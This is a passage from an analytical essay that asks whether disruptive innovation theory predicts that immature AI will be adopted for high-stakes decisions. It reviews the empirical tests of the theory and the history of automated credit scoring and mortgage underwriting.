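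Even if nobody can have too much safety, a less safe product may still win customers, because a service can overshoot on one quality while falling short on another, as the online steel exchanges showed. Christensen's example is insulin, which manufacturers extracted from the pancreases of cows and pigs. Between 1925 and 1980 they reduced its impurities from 50,000 parts per million to 10. Eli Lilly then spent nearly $1 billion on a completely pure insulin, identical to the human kind, and priced it 25% higher. Sales grew slowly because most patients were content with pork insulin. Meanwhile the Danish company Novo earned a 30% premium for an insulin pen that cut injection time from a minute or two to under ten seconds.

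Insulin is a high-stakes product, so the example shows that overshoot can occur in medicine despite the doctor's objection. But a fraction of a percent of patients developed resistance to animal insulin, and they needed the better product. A product can therefore be more than good enough for nearly everyone in a market while a few people still need a better one.

The same distinction applies to benefit claims. A decision on a claim can't be too accurate, but a claimant might gladly give up a long interview to get an answer the same day. An AI system could therefore be chosen for its speed before it was accurate enough.

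Poverty can also look like overshoot. A tenant who will not pay more for a better lawyer may need one but be unable to afford it, and the price test does not distinguish this tenant from one whose current lawyer is good enough. New-market disruption avoids this problem because it requires only that some people go without the service, so it more naturally explains how AI might enter law or medicine from below. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald list cardiovascular surgery among the industries in which studies have supported the theory, so they did not consider high stakes in themselves a barrier to disruption.

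### When it pays to launch an immature product

*Disruptive Timing* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines early entry directly, as a game between two firms. The entrant decides whether and when to launch a new technology, at a one-off cost. The incumbent then decides whether and when to abandon its existing technology for the new one, also at a one-off cost. Each firm tries to maximise its profits, giving later profits less weight than earlier ones.

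In the model, a product's strength is what customers will pay for it. Strength grows with general progress, such as better chips, which helps every firm that uses the technology. It also grows with a firm's own experience, which helps only that firm and starts to build up only when the firm begins selling a product based on the technology. An incumbent that switches to a new technology loses the experience it has built up with the old one.

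In an invented example, the incumbent's product starts at 10 points and gains 3 a year, 1 from general progress and 2 from experience. The new technology starts at 6 and gains 2 a year from general progress. After five years the old product has reached 25 and the new technology 16, so the incumbent would give up 9 points by switching then, compared with 4 today. The entrant can therefore deter the incumbent from switching by delaying its own launch. If it launches in year five, experience adds another 2 points a year, so its product improves by 4 points a year to the incumbent's 3 and catches up nine years later.

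Now suppose general progress adds 5 points a year to the new technology. After two years both technologies score 16 points, and the incumbent can switch without losing anything. An entrant that launched at the start would by then have 20 points, because it would also have two years of experience. It would keep that 4-point lead permanently, since both firms would improve at the same rate from then on. An entrant that had also waited two years would have no lead.

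Early entry makes it harder for the incumbent to respond when the new technology's advantage in general progress, *μ*_d − *μ*_e, exceeds the incumbent's yearly gain from experience, *ℓ*_e, and delay makes it harder when the advantage is smaller than that gain. The entrant's share of the market is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/β)), where Δ is its lead in points and β measures how much customers' tastes differ. With β at 4, the early entrant in the fast example starts with 27% of the market and has 73% after two years.

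When general progress is fast and both one-off costs are low enough, the entrant may launch at once while the incumbent lets it take customers and switches later. Chu and colleagues call this passing disruption. If entry costs more, the entrant waits for the technology to mature somewhat. They illustrate this with Samsung's first folding phone, which went on sale in 2019 with a hinge that let in dust and a screen that a fingernail could scratch. The phone lost a lot of money, but by 2025 Samsung was on its seventh generation and Apple had yet to release a rival.

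Chu and colleagues suggest that passing disruption may also describe ChatGPT and Google. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. Google may have been rational to delay its response, because immediately switching its search engine to generative AI would have cost it tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit. Many observers nevertheless concluded that it had been slow to see the threat. Penconek and Pagliarani (2025), in *Disruptive innovation*, likewise find that an incumbent can sometimes do best by responding late. Chu and colleagues add that nobody can yet tell whether Google will recover, because an incumbent that is waiting looks the same from outside as one that is failing.

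Chu and colleagues use "immature" in a commercial sense, referring to the high cost of running the models, legal risks and the lack of a business model that covers expenses. Wrong answers count only if they reduce what customers will pay or add to the firm's costs. A buyer of Samsung's phone could see the scratches, but an error that makes a claimant lose her home and costs the city nothing doesn't change any quantity in the model.

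The model does help explain why a firm might want to launch before its product is ready, since the firm gains experience only once the product is in use. In a high-stakes service, some of that experience comes from making errors on real people. A rule requiring evidence of reliability before launch would raise the cost of entry, which in the model delays the entrant or keeps it out. Incumbents may want such rules for their own reasons, and Chu and colleagues list lobbying for burdensome regulation among incumbents' defences. The model also assumes that technologies improve linearly, and its creators acknowledge that this assumption fits AI poorly.

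### How the Christensen Institute sees AI

The Clayton Christensen Institute, a think tank that carries on Christensen's work, does not regard AI as disruptive in itself. Horn (2024) argues in *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?* that whether AI is disruptive depends on the business that uses it. Horn turns the theory's main conditions into four tests for that business: whom it serves first, whether its product or service is worse by the usual measures, whether that product or service is simpler or cheaper and can stay so as the business moves upmarket, and whether established firms have reason to ignore the business.

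A chatbot that gives legal advice to tenants who can't afford a lawyer could pass all four tests. To pass, a product must be worse than the existing service. That requirement is reasonable for a radio but alarming for legal advice, and none of the tests covers what happens when the product is wrong.

By these tests, most AI in health care is not disruptive. Hogg (2025), in *3 Health Care Predictions for 2026*, calls AI a resource and finds that it has worked best in billing, note-taking and support for clinical decisions. Hospitals and clinics use it to do their existing work more efficiently, and Hogg does not expect 2026 to be the year it transforms how they deliver care. But support for clinical decisions can affect a patient's treatment, so AI has reached consequential work as a sustaining innovation, bought by established organisations, without starting at the bottom of the market.

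Ojomo (2025), in *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, comes closest to the worry that AI will enter high-stakes work early. Ojomo expects organisations to use AI first for narrow, assistive tasks and then, as it improves and becomes cheaper, for core work, including decision-making. Ojomo attributes this shift to lower costs, new markets and competition, but does not specify how reliable a system must be before it takes over decisions. Ojomo also thinks whether society benefits will depend more on institutions and incentives than on the technology.

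### What the theory leaves out

Disruption theory can explain why cheap AI might first be used by people whom professionals serve badly, and why the professionals wouldn't resist. A law firm loses nothing when a chatbot takes on tenants who could never have paid its fees. But without that resistance, bad legal advice is more likely to go unchallenged, because rival lawyers are among the people best able to notice it and most motivated to complain about it.

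Predicting early entry also requires knowing who bears the consequences of an error in the particular service, how soon the error is discovered, and whether anyone has the power to forbid the system's use. These facts would matter just as much for an expensive system.

The speed of disruption also matters. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald note that Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest integrated steelmakers, while the personal computer maker Compaq caught up with the minicomputer company DEC in 12 years. They regard fast and slow disruptions as the same process. That may be true for a firm facing disruption, but courts and regulators need time to learn how a system fails. If a trial takes two years and the vendor replaces its model every six months, the results will apply to a system three or four versions out of date.

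## How well has disruption theory predicted real markets?

Christensen developed the theory by studying industries in which entrants had already won. Researchers have since tested whether markets usually behave as it predicts. Most of the tests concern overshoot and the fall of established firms. Fewer concern whether buyers adopt cheap, inferior products, and none measures whether they do so before anyone has shown that the products are safe.

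### Stories chosen after the event

Danneels pointed out in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004) that all of Christensen's case studies were of disruptive technologies that succeeded. Others, such as the Iridium satellite phone system, failed. Suppose 200 new technologies enter various markets, half with products inferior to the existing ones and half with better products. Ten of the inferior ones and twenty of the better ones beat the established firms. A researcher who studies only the ten inferior winners will find ten real cases of disruption but won't learn that starting with a better product worked twice as often.

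Danneels also objected that Christensen gave no clear criteria for recognising a disruptive technology in advance. The two lines of the theory's diagram are easy to draw once the history is known, but drawing them beforehand requires forecasting both what customers will want and what a young technology will be able to do. Some well-known cases also lack features that Christensen called typical. Amazon started in the mainstream market, digital cameras cost more than film cameras, and DVDs had a better picture than videocassettes from the start. Danneels recommended following an unselected group of technologies, such as all those from one scientific field, even if that took decades.

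The historian Jill Lepore brought similar criticisms to a wide audience in the *New Yorker* in 2014. The article re-examined Christensen's own examples, using company histories, annual reports and oral histories that Lepore lists in *A Note about Sources* (2014). According to Slate (2014), Lepore found that Seagate, Christensen's prime example of a company disrupted by smaller disk drives, was still a leader in its industry, while many of the entrants had failed. Lepore also called the theory circular: a company that doesn't disrupt will fail, and if it fails, that must be because it didn't disrupt. But Lepore picked the counterexamples, so, as Slate noted, they don't refute the theory any more than Christensen's examples prove it.

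Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author on *The Innovator's Solution*, replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that case studies are for building a theory, and that testing one that predicts only probabilities takes statistics on a whole population of cases. He is right, but this also means we can't use the famous examples to estimate how often disruption happens.

Raynor had a better answer to the charge that the theory is circular. Before the outcome is known, anyone can check whether a company meets the theory's conditions, such as starting in a market that established firms consider unimportant. Christensen denied ever having defined disruption by its result, and offered Danneels a letter of apology and a retraction if anyone could find a case where he had.

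### Seventy-seven cases

The doctor's remark about surgery comes from a study by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh in MIT Sloan Management Review. They took all 77 of their examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*, so the selection favoured the theory. They asked one or more experts on each case yes-or-no questions, without mentioning disruption until the end. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh recorded the answer that supported the theory.

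| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 |
| The improvement outran what most customers could absorb | 17 |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 |
| Established firms floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The seven cases that met every condition include Amazon, Salesforce and QuickBooks, the accounting program that did without an audit trail.

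The total is so low mainly because the experts found overshoot in only 17 cases. The question's wording may have contributed. It referred to "most customers", but low-end disruption needs overshoot only among the least demanding customers, and new-market disruption doesn't need it at all. In the earlier invented example, the entrant arrived before the established product had overshot mainstream customers' needs, and still won. The answers do count heavily against a stronger claim in *The Innovator's Solution*, that products almost always improve faster than customers in any given tier can use the improvements.

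Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would leave out overshoot. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, he calls it a "side-show" because a firm can serve its current customers well and still get into trouble. Gans would discard the 24 cases in which established firms weren't improving, since the theory is about well-run companies, and count how many of the other 53 ended in failure. Based on the published totals, between 24 and 48 of those 53 cases involved floundering firms, or 45% to 91%. Gans also wants a stricter test of failure than floundering, which would lower the figure.

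Baatartogtokh replied in a comment on Gans's post that overshoot can't be dropped from the theory, because in Christensen's account overshoot gives the entrant an opening. If so, low-end disruption will be rare in fields such as surgery. The theory would cover more markets if Gans is right, but it would need some other reason for buyers to accept an inferior product.

Other defenders attacked the study's design. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that King and Baatartogtokh had surveyed only 79 experts for 77 cases and had tested only four of the theory's elements. The first objection has some force, because a single expert's judgement settled most cases. King and Baatartogtokh accept that some experts may be wrong but think a few random errors would not change the overall result. The second objection doesn't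 help the theory, since testing more elements could not increase the number of cases that meet all of them.

King and Baatartogtokh also looked for other reasons entrants had won. In at least 40% of the cases, changed conditions had made large scale more profitable, so only a few firms, old or new, could survive. For example, ice-cooled railway cars let a few big meatpackers supply whole regions that local butchers had served.

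In at least 30% of the cases, entrants outnumbered established firms. Suppose 5 established firms and 95 start-ups each try a different way of selling online, and each has the same chance of finding the best one. A start-up will find it 95% of the time, even if the established firms make no mistakes. An observer who sees only the winner could easily conclude that the established firms had failed to see the opportunity.

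### How often do established firms fall?

Christensen wrote that disruptors displace leading firms "nearly every time". The experts King and Baatartogtokh consulted thought leading firms had floundered in 62% of the cases. In the rest, old and new businesses served different customers, or the innovation helped the established firms, as credit scoring helped business lenders.

The evidence from disk drives, where the theory began, is mixed too. Danneels reviewed several later studies of the industry. One found the full pattern, with entrants winning and established firms failing, only in the move to 5.25-inch drives. Two others found that firms with more experience or revenue from older drives were more likely to enter the new markets and more likely to survive. These two studies don't directly contradict Christensen, because they didn't measure who led the market, and a firm can survive but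 lose its lead. American leaders lost their positions when drive technology changed, while Japanese leaders kept theirs. The two countries differed in, among other things, how easily skilled staff changed jobs and how much venture capital start-ups could raise.

Established firms introduced about 75% of the radical innovations in office products and consumer durables after the Second World War, according to a study that Danneels cites. This finding is consistent with disruption theory. The study defined a radical innovation as one that uses new technology and gives customers substantially more. Christensen would have called most of these sustaining innovations, and he expected established firms to lead in them. Mechanical excavators are a better example for his purposes, because only 4 of the 30 makers of cable-operated machines took up hydraulics.

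The broadest test, Sood and Tellis's *Demystifying Disruption* (2011), studied 36 technologies from seven markets instead of famous business stories. It defines a "lower attack" as a new technology starting out with worse performance than the dominant one, which is how a potentially disruptive technology should begin. Established firms introduced such technologies as often as entrants did, and the technologies rarely disrupted firms. Both a lower attack and introduction by an entrant reduced the hazard of disruption, meaning the chance that it happens in a given period if it hasn't happened yet. In many cases, old and new technologies overtook each other more than once or continued to coexist.

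Defenders can reply that the theory never required established firms to collapse. Raynor's example is the mobile phone, which took business from landlines without bankrupting any major American landline company. But in 2003 Christensen and Raynor wrote that disruptors with a foothold are "on a path that will ultimately crush the incumbents". Raynor now describes disruption as a theory of how entrants succeed, which is more plausible than the 2003 version but predicts less.

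The growth of Nucor, a minimill steel company, shows that an entrant can succeed from the bottom of a market, but it is hard to tell how much of US Steel's decline Nucor caused. Raynor reports that Nucor had revenue of $21 million in 1966, compared with US Steel's $4.4 billion, and that by 2012 both had about $19 billion. Lepore blamed US Steel's difficulties more on labour problems than on minimills. King and Baatartogtokh note that American steelmakers, while trade barriers protected them, had agreed to health care and pension costs they could not afford once the barriers fell.

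### An AI industry, 1952 to 2010

Some disruptors end up working with the firms they set out to beat. *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2014) studied 579 companies in speech recognition, a branch of AI that began in 1952 with a Bell Laboratories machine that recognised spoken digits. The study followed the industry through 2010, largely using about 15,000 pages of trade journals.

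They identified three potentially disruptive technologies. Software-only systems (1990) needed no special chips, which made them cheaper and more convenient but limited their vocabulary and accuracy. Word-spotting (1992) picked out a few key words, such as "operator" or "collect call", and ignored the rest of what a caller said. Grammar-free recognition (2001) let people speak freely instead of using set phrases. A fifth of the companies (118) adopted one of these technologies within three years of its introduction. When these companies entered the industry, their systems recognised about half as many words as other companies' systems did. Their sales per employee also started lower but eventually overtook those of the other companies.

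Of these early adopters, 15 (12.7%) first competed for customers with their own products and later switched to cooperation, which meant licensing their technology or selling the company on good terms. Among the other 461 companies, 36 (7.8%) did the same, so the switch was uncommon in both groups. Marx and colleagues followed year by year the companies that had started by competing, and found that those adopting a disruptive technology were about four times as likely to switch. They warn that this association may not be causal, because companies choose their own strategies.

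Vlingo, an early adopter of grammar-free recognition, first offered its own smartphone app and later licensed the technology to phone makers. One of its founders recalled that the app helped prove the technology worked. Established firms have a reason to wait for such proof, as the incumbent does when facing an entrant in Chu and colleagues' game-theoretic model. Marx and colleagues add that if an established firm can make a deal later, it would rather let the entrant run the first market test and bear the risk.

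That risk is mostly financial for a phone app, but claimants would share it if the product were a system for deciding benefit claims. An established supplier could also later adopt the technology just because it had sold well.

Marx and colleagues expect entrants to replace leading companies more often in some industries than in others. In drug development they rarely have, despite decades of radical innovation in how researchers discover drugs. Strong patents make it safer for a small biotechnology firm to negotiate with a large drug company, and most small firms can't afford to get a drug through regulation and into sales channels alone.

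### Predictions made in advance

In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors published forecasts for six industries. Christensen and colleagues later reported that four of the forecasts were correct. Coin tosses would get at least four right about a third of the time, so this result only weakly supports the theory.

Several of Christensen's other forecasts failed. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that disk drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier small formats. Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print. They replied that Marks was making "exactly the mistake we warn against", but Marks was right. By 2015, when King and Baatartogtokh published their study, nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch formats dominated.

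Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt radiation-based medical imaging. Instead, X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound stayed confined to specialised uses such as prenatal care. The head of medical imaging at a major American hospital told King and Baatartogtokh that there was "no chance" of ultrasound displacing radiation in the foreseeable future. The theory's diagram allows for this outcome if doctors can use every improvement in the established product, but a forecaster would have had to know in 2003 that they could.

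In 2007 Christensen also predicted that the iPhone would not succeed. Raynor counts the iPhone as a sustaining innovation because Apple targeted its rivals' core customers. The theory predicts that an entrant that does this will probably fail, so its prediction was wrong for the iPhone.

Lepore also cited the failure of the Disruptive Growth Fund, which opened in 2000 and closed in 2002. Raynor replied that Christensen had neither launched nor managed it. Nobody can tell whether the fund's managers applied the theory without knowing which shares it held, so its losses are weak evidence against the theory.

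The best evidence in the theory's favour comes from Intel. Between about 1995 and 2005, a group inside the company gave 48 new ventures seed money of between $250,000 and $2 million each. Researchers who did not know what had become of the ventures used their business plans to predict which would survive, following two rules:

- A sustaining innovation succeeds if Intel is already established in the market it is aimed at, and otherwise fails.
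- A disruptive innovation succeeds if Intel sets up an autonomous unit to pursue it, and otherwise fails.

Christensen and colleagues report that these rules predicted the outcomes better than chance, by a statistically significant margin.

Raynor then tested whether other people could use the theory. Business students at three universities each read six disguised plans from the Intel group and predicted which ventures would survive. Their picks did no better than the whole group, of which about 10% survived. After basic teaching in disruption theory, the students judged six more plans and did significantly better. *Disruption theory as a predictor of innovation success/failure* (Raynor, 2011) reports that they became up to 50% more accurate and that up to 15% of the ventures they chose survived.

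A rise from 10% to 15% would be valuable to an investor, but 85% of the chosen ventures still failed. The publisher of Raynor's *The Innovator's Manifesto* says more than 300 students took part, but they all judged ventures from the same group of 48, of which only about five survived. If the rules fit two or three of those five by chance, every class that learned the rules would appear to confirm the theory. Solving this problem would require more ventures rather than more students.

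The students might also have improved through practice, but a review in the magazine strategy+business makes this less likely. It reports that students used several theories and that disruption theory predicted best. Intel's leader, Andy Grove, also admired Christensen's work and applied it at the company, so ventures that fitted the theory may have received more support for that reason. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that a venture's survival is only a rough substitute for market leadership, which is what the theory is about.

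The Intel results and those of Sood and Tellis can both be true. A venture that starts in an undemanding market may be more likely to survive and still never threaten a larger firm. Survival may be the more relevant outcome for the worry about AI, because a cheap system can harm people without driving any firm out of the market.

### Do buyers choose the cheap, inferior product?

Sood and Tellis found that new technologies that started out inferior to the dominant technology were no cheaper than older technologies. In a later article, Sood and Tellis (2014) report that a lower price improved a new technology's chances, but that quality mattered more. More expensive technologies also succeeded when they were better.

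These results weaken the case for expecting AI to spread just because it costs less. But they come from a mixture of markets, and a 95% price advantage, as in the housing example, might matter where an advantage of a few per cent would not. "Quality" in such studies also means quality that buyers notice, and a city may never hear about many of its wrong decisions.

Buyers may also accept a worse product for reasons other than price. Raynor points out that early mobile phones cost much more than landlines but worked where landlines didn't. Sood and Tellis likewise found that every new technology brought a new quality, which then became more important to competition.

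Speech recognition is the closest precedent for inferior AI finding buyers. Word-spotting suited a telephone company that only needed to route collect calls, because that task didn't require understanding whole sentences. But Marx and colleagues looked at three technologies that improved after a poor start, so Danneels's objection applies here too. We can't tell from their results how many equally poor technologies never improved.

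### Commercial success and safety

All these researchers measured success commercially. In the original disk drive research, Christensen counted a company as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any single year between 1977 and 1989. Lepore called this definition arbitrary, and Raynor answered that any definition of business success would be arbitrary. His answer is reasonable for disk drives, but a maker of unsafe medical software could easily meet the same revenue standard.

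Lepore raised the question of harm, arguing that doctors and teachers have obligations to patients and students that a disk-drive manufacturer does not have to its customers. Raynor accepted that using the theory in such fields was open to legitimate debate, but pointed out that law and accounting firms have professional obligations too. Raynor argued that the theory requires only a market efficient enough for consumers' choices to decide which products succeed, but benefit claimants make no such choice.

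Lepore and Raynor also disagreed about the 2008 financial crisis. Lepore attributed it to disruptive innovation in finance, including subprime mortgages. Raynor replied that these products were not disruptive, because they involved no new business model, no improving technology and no customers whom established lenders found unattractive. Even if Raynor is right about how to classify the mortgages, his tests don't distinguish safe products from dangerous ones.

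To find out whether adoption comes before safety, a researcher would need three dates for each product: when people first used it for consequential work, when someone showed it was reliable in that use, and when someone could first catch and correct its errors. The sample would also have to include products that buyers rejected or put off adopting. None of the tests of disruption theory included these dates.

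For speech recognition, the second date may be impossible to find. In September 1981 one company claimed that its system was 85% accurate. A month later another claimed 90%, and by the following February a third company claimed 99%. In 1982 the US National Bureau of Standards complained of an "untenable situation" in which nearly every vendor claimed 99% accuracy. Two years later, when companies were already selling these systems, the National Research Council found that the field still had no uniform procedure for comparing and evaluating them. Marx and colleagues could not use the accuracy claims to compare the quality of the early products, so they compared vocabulary sizes instead.

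## What happened when lenders automated credit decisions?

Credit scoring uses a statistical formula to decide who gets a loan. Lenders have used it since the 1950s, so its history shows what they knew about its accuracy when they adopted it and how long it took before the law changed. Christensen and Raynor listed it among their examples of disruption. It is also a closer parallel to AI than steel or disk drives, because the lender chooses the system but its decisions affect the applicant.

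### How a scorecard works

The first commercial scorecards were printed sheets of cardboard. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, traces them to Fair, Isaac, which William Fair and Earl Isaac founded in California in 1956. A clerk asked the applicant a set of questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. The clerks had no calculators, so the method could not require multiplication. The lender's managers set the cut-off, the lowest score they would accept.

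To set the points, an analyst took a sample of the lender's old loans, often recorded by hand on ledger cards, and compared what borrowers had said when they applied with whether they later repaid. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) says that builders of modern scorecards typically use logistic regression. This method estimates the logarithm of the odds of repayment, where the odds are the number of good loans for each bad one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an answer that doubles the odds always adds the same number of points.

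Suppose that among renters without a bank account, five repay for every one who defaults. Owning a home doubles those odds, and so does having a bank account. If each doubling is worth 20 points, a renter without an account scores 0, a homeowner without an account scores 20 (odds of 10 to 1), and a homeowner with an account scores 40 (20 to 1). A lender that earns $100 on a good loan and loses $900 on a bad one breaks even at odds of 9 to 1, or about 17 points. It therefore refuses renters without bank accounts, although five out of six would have repaid.

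A typical scorecard uses eight to fifteen characteristics. A traditional rule of thumb is that its builders need data on at least 1,500 bad loans. They test the scorecard on loans they held back from the analysis.

### From small loans to mortgages

Fair, Isaac first offered its idea by letter to fifty large lenders, and only American Investment replied. The company made small consumer loans from offices around the country. It began using scorecards in 1958 and had a system for all 800 of its offices by 1960.

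Large stores adopted scoring at about the same time. The Federal Reserve Board reports that most of the largest American banks, finance companies and credit card issuers used scoring by the end of the 1970s. In the late 1980s lenders began buying scores based on credit bureau records, which let them assess people who had never been their customers. Scoring then spread to mortgages and small-business loans.

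Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, began piloting its Loan Prospector system in 1994 and released it in 1995. Fannie Mae, its larger counterpart, released its own system around the same time. By 2002, about two-thirds of home mortgages went through automated systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

Credit scoring spread most easily where lenders had many similar loans with recorded outcomes, which is only loosely related to how much was at stake. Scoring reached store credit before mortgages, and being refused a mortgage usually matters more. But some lenders to poorer people adopted it late. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examines a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. The company started scoring applicants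 only in 2001. Lenders still judged multimillion-dollar business loans individually in 2007, because each one was different.

Scoring also did little to displace established lenders, and according to the 77-case study in MIT Sloan Management Review, it helped them. Fair, Isaac sold its scorecards to existing lenders rather than competing with them for borrowers. In Christensen's terms, that looks more like a sustaining innovation than low-end disruption.

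### What did lenders know about its accuracy?

Lenders compared early credit scoring with their staff's judgement but kept most of the results private. Fair, Isaac's tests suggested that a scorecard was useful only for the kind of borrower and loan it was based on, so the company built a new one for each client. A lender therefore had some evidence from its past customers, but applicants and the public had almost none.

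Several mortgage lenders first tried to automate credit decisions in the early 1990s by building AI systems that copied the reasoning of underwriters, the staff who judge whether a loan is too risky. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) reports that by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted that these systems were accurate. Mortgage defaults are rare, so a single underwriter sees too few of them to learn how to weigh one risk against another, and the systems that copied underwriters had the same weakness.

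Freddie Mac instead estimated the risks from large numbers of past loans. It summarised the results in a one-page worksheet that assigned "risk units" to each application, with a suggested limit of 15. For example, a borrower with a 10% deposit and debt payments above half of income got 30 units for the payments but lost 16 for an excellent credit score, leaving a total of 14, within the limit. Another borrower with the same deposit and much lower debt payments, but a mediocre credit score, got 17 and was over the limit.

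The company got to test the worksheet after it bought about 1,000 mortgages from one lender and found that many seemed to fall outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half. Over the next few years, loans that failed the worksheet ended in foreclosure almost three times as often as loans that passed, but loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as loans they approved.

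*Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) compared the same underwriters' decisions with those of the 1995 version of Loan Prospector. Loans that only the system accepted became seriously overdue at about a fifth of the average rate, while those that only the underwriters accepted did so at 1.75 times the average.

This is good evidence because the loans already existed, so Freddie Mac could see what happened to those that one method or the other would have refused. But the loans came from one lender, which had already approved them all, and Freddie Mac was testing its own product. The underwriters might have done better on a full range of applicants, including obviously bad risks.

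The loans dated from 1993 and 1994, so several years of results could not have been available when Loan Prospector came out in 1995. Freddie Mac did have earlier evidence, including a 1992 study that found general credit scores helped predict mortgage default. But many people doubted that the system would work, and Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae for written assurances that automation would be good for borrowers. Freddie Mac answered in 1996, after the launch.

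Loan Prospector marked doubtful applications "caution" and left the decision to an underwriter. If underwriters generally did as badly as those in Freddie Mac's test, this safeguard would have corrected few of the system's errors.

Freddie Mac loosened the system's standards as it grew more confident. The 1995 version accepted 45% of the test loans, slightly fewer than the underwriters did, while the 2000 version accepted 87%. Even that 87% had a lower rate of serious delinquency than the half that the underwriters had accepted.

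The worksheet was far cheaper than human review and also more accurate, so these results don't fit the worry about cheap systems that are merely adequate.

### Why lenders had reason to check

A lender that keeps its loans loses money when borrowers default, and it may learn of the defaults quickly. At the used-car company, about 35% of loans defaulted within a year, and a repossessed car brought in only about $1,200 on average. The company spent several years developing and testing its scoring system before using it.

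Einav and colleagues estimate that scoring raised profits by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of around $9,000. Before scoring, the company asked every buyer for a deposit of at least $600. Afterwards, it asked the riskiest applicants for as much as $1,500, which deterred some of them, and let safer applicants borrow more for better cars. The estimate compares the year before scoring with the year after, with no unscored group as a control, but profits rose at every dealership.

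Credit scoring that satisfied the lender could still lead to bad outcomes for borrowers. In the first year of scoring, 50% of borrowers in the third of applicants rated safest repaid in full, compared with 31% in the third rated riskiest. That difference was valuable to a company charging nearly 30% interest, but half of the borrowers it rated safest still did not finish paying, and those who defaulted could lose both the car and their deposit.

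The incentive to check also weakens if the lender sells its loans. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting the information lenders use to judge borrowers makes it easier to bundle loans and sell them to investors. A standard score reassures buyers that the seller doesn't know much more than they do, but once the loans are sold, the seller has less at stake if the score is wrong. Freddie Mac's arrangement was safer in this respect because Freddie Mac designed and tested the scorecard for the loans it bought.

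### Applicants who never get the chance to repay

Lenders learn much less about people they wrongly refuse. In the earlier example, the lender turns away renters without bank accounts because their odds of repaying are 5 to 1. Suppose those odds later improve to 11 to 1. Out of 600 applicants, 550 would now repay, and lending to all 600 would earn the lender $10,000. But the lender no longer lends to this group, so its records don't show the change and it will keep refusing them. Its default rate will look as good as before.

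The lender could find out by lending to 60 of them at random. If the odds were still 5 to 1, it would lose about $4,000. The lender has to weigh that loss against its own possible profit, which doesn't include what a loan would be worth to the applicants. Credit bureau records can provide some of the missing information, since someone refused by one lender may borrow from another and repay, but they can't show whether a person refused by every lender would have repaid.

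The Federal Reserve Board faced the same problem when it assessed credit scoring, because it could observe repayment only among people who had received credit. Poon points out that early scorecards largely reproduced a lender's past choices. If a lender had never served a certain group, its files could not show how that group would behave.

Comparing strict and lenient loan officers can sometimes show whether refused applicants would have repaid. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Pathania and colleagues (2021) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners roughly at random. Lenient examiners approved some applicants whom strict ones would have refused, and those loans showed how such applicants repaid. Judged by long-run profit, the examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants, but this bias did not appear in the short-run measure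 the company used to evaluate examiners. Although people made these decisions, a scoring system designed around the same short-run measure could easily have the same bias.

### When did the law arrive?

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, 16 years after the first commercial scorecards for small consumer loans and two decades before Loan Prospector.

The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the act, bars scores from using race, religion, sex or marital status. A score may use age only in restricted ways, and only if the scoring system is empirically based and "demonstrably and statistically sound". This condition requires evidence of accuracy only from lenders whose scores use age. Regulators also review banks' scoring systems when they inspect the banks for compliance with consumer protection laws.

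Public evidence on fairness came much later. Credit records don't include race, and federal law generally prevents lenders from asking about it except for mortgages. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board published the first study to combine a large national sample of credit records, covering about 300,000 people, with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. In every demographic group, people with higher scores had fewer serious delinquencies. But recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, because their short American credit histories made them look like young borrowers. Black borrowers repaid less well, on average, than others with the same scores.

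The study followed borrowers for only 18 months, in a fairly good economy. The Board warned that more people might default in worse times. In a recession, a score can still rank borrowers correctly while borrowers at every score become less likely to repay. Lenders that keep the same cut-off then lose money on loans at that score, which used to break even.

Scoring also made errors in credit records harder to catch. A loan officer who reads an application may notice a mistake in the record, but a formula uses whatever record it gets. A 2003 change in the law gave Americans the right to a free copy of their records each year, which leaves much of the checking to them.

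### Automated lending now

In 2023, about two-thirds of new US mortgages still went through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). The study found a consequence that no test of individual loans would reveal. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector gave less weight than human underwriters did to a borrower's debt payments relative to income, so it allowed larger loans. Fannie Mae's system at first mostly automated the old rules, so its users were a useful comparison group.

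Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. House prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years where these lenders' market share was one standard deviation higher. Prices in different places also moved together more closely when lenders there relied on the same systems. Foote and colleagues had concluded that the technology did not materially affect house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that that conclusion assumed lenders adopted the technology all at once, when they did so gradually.

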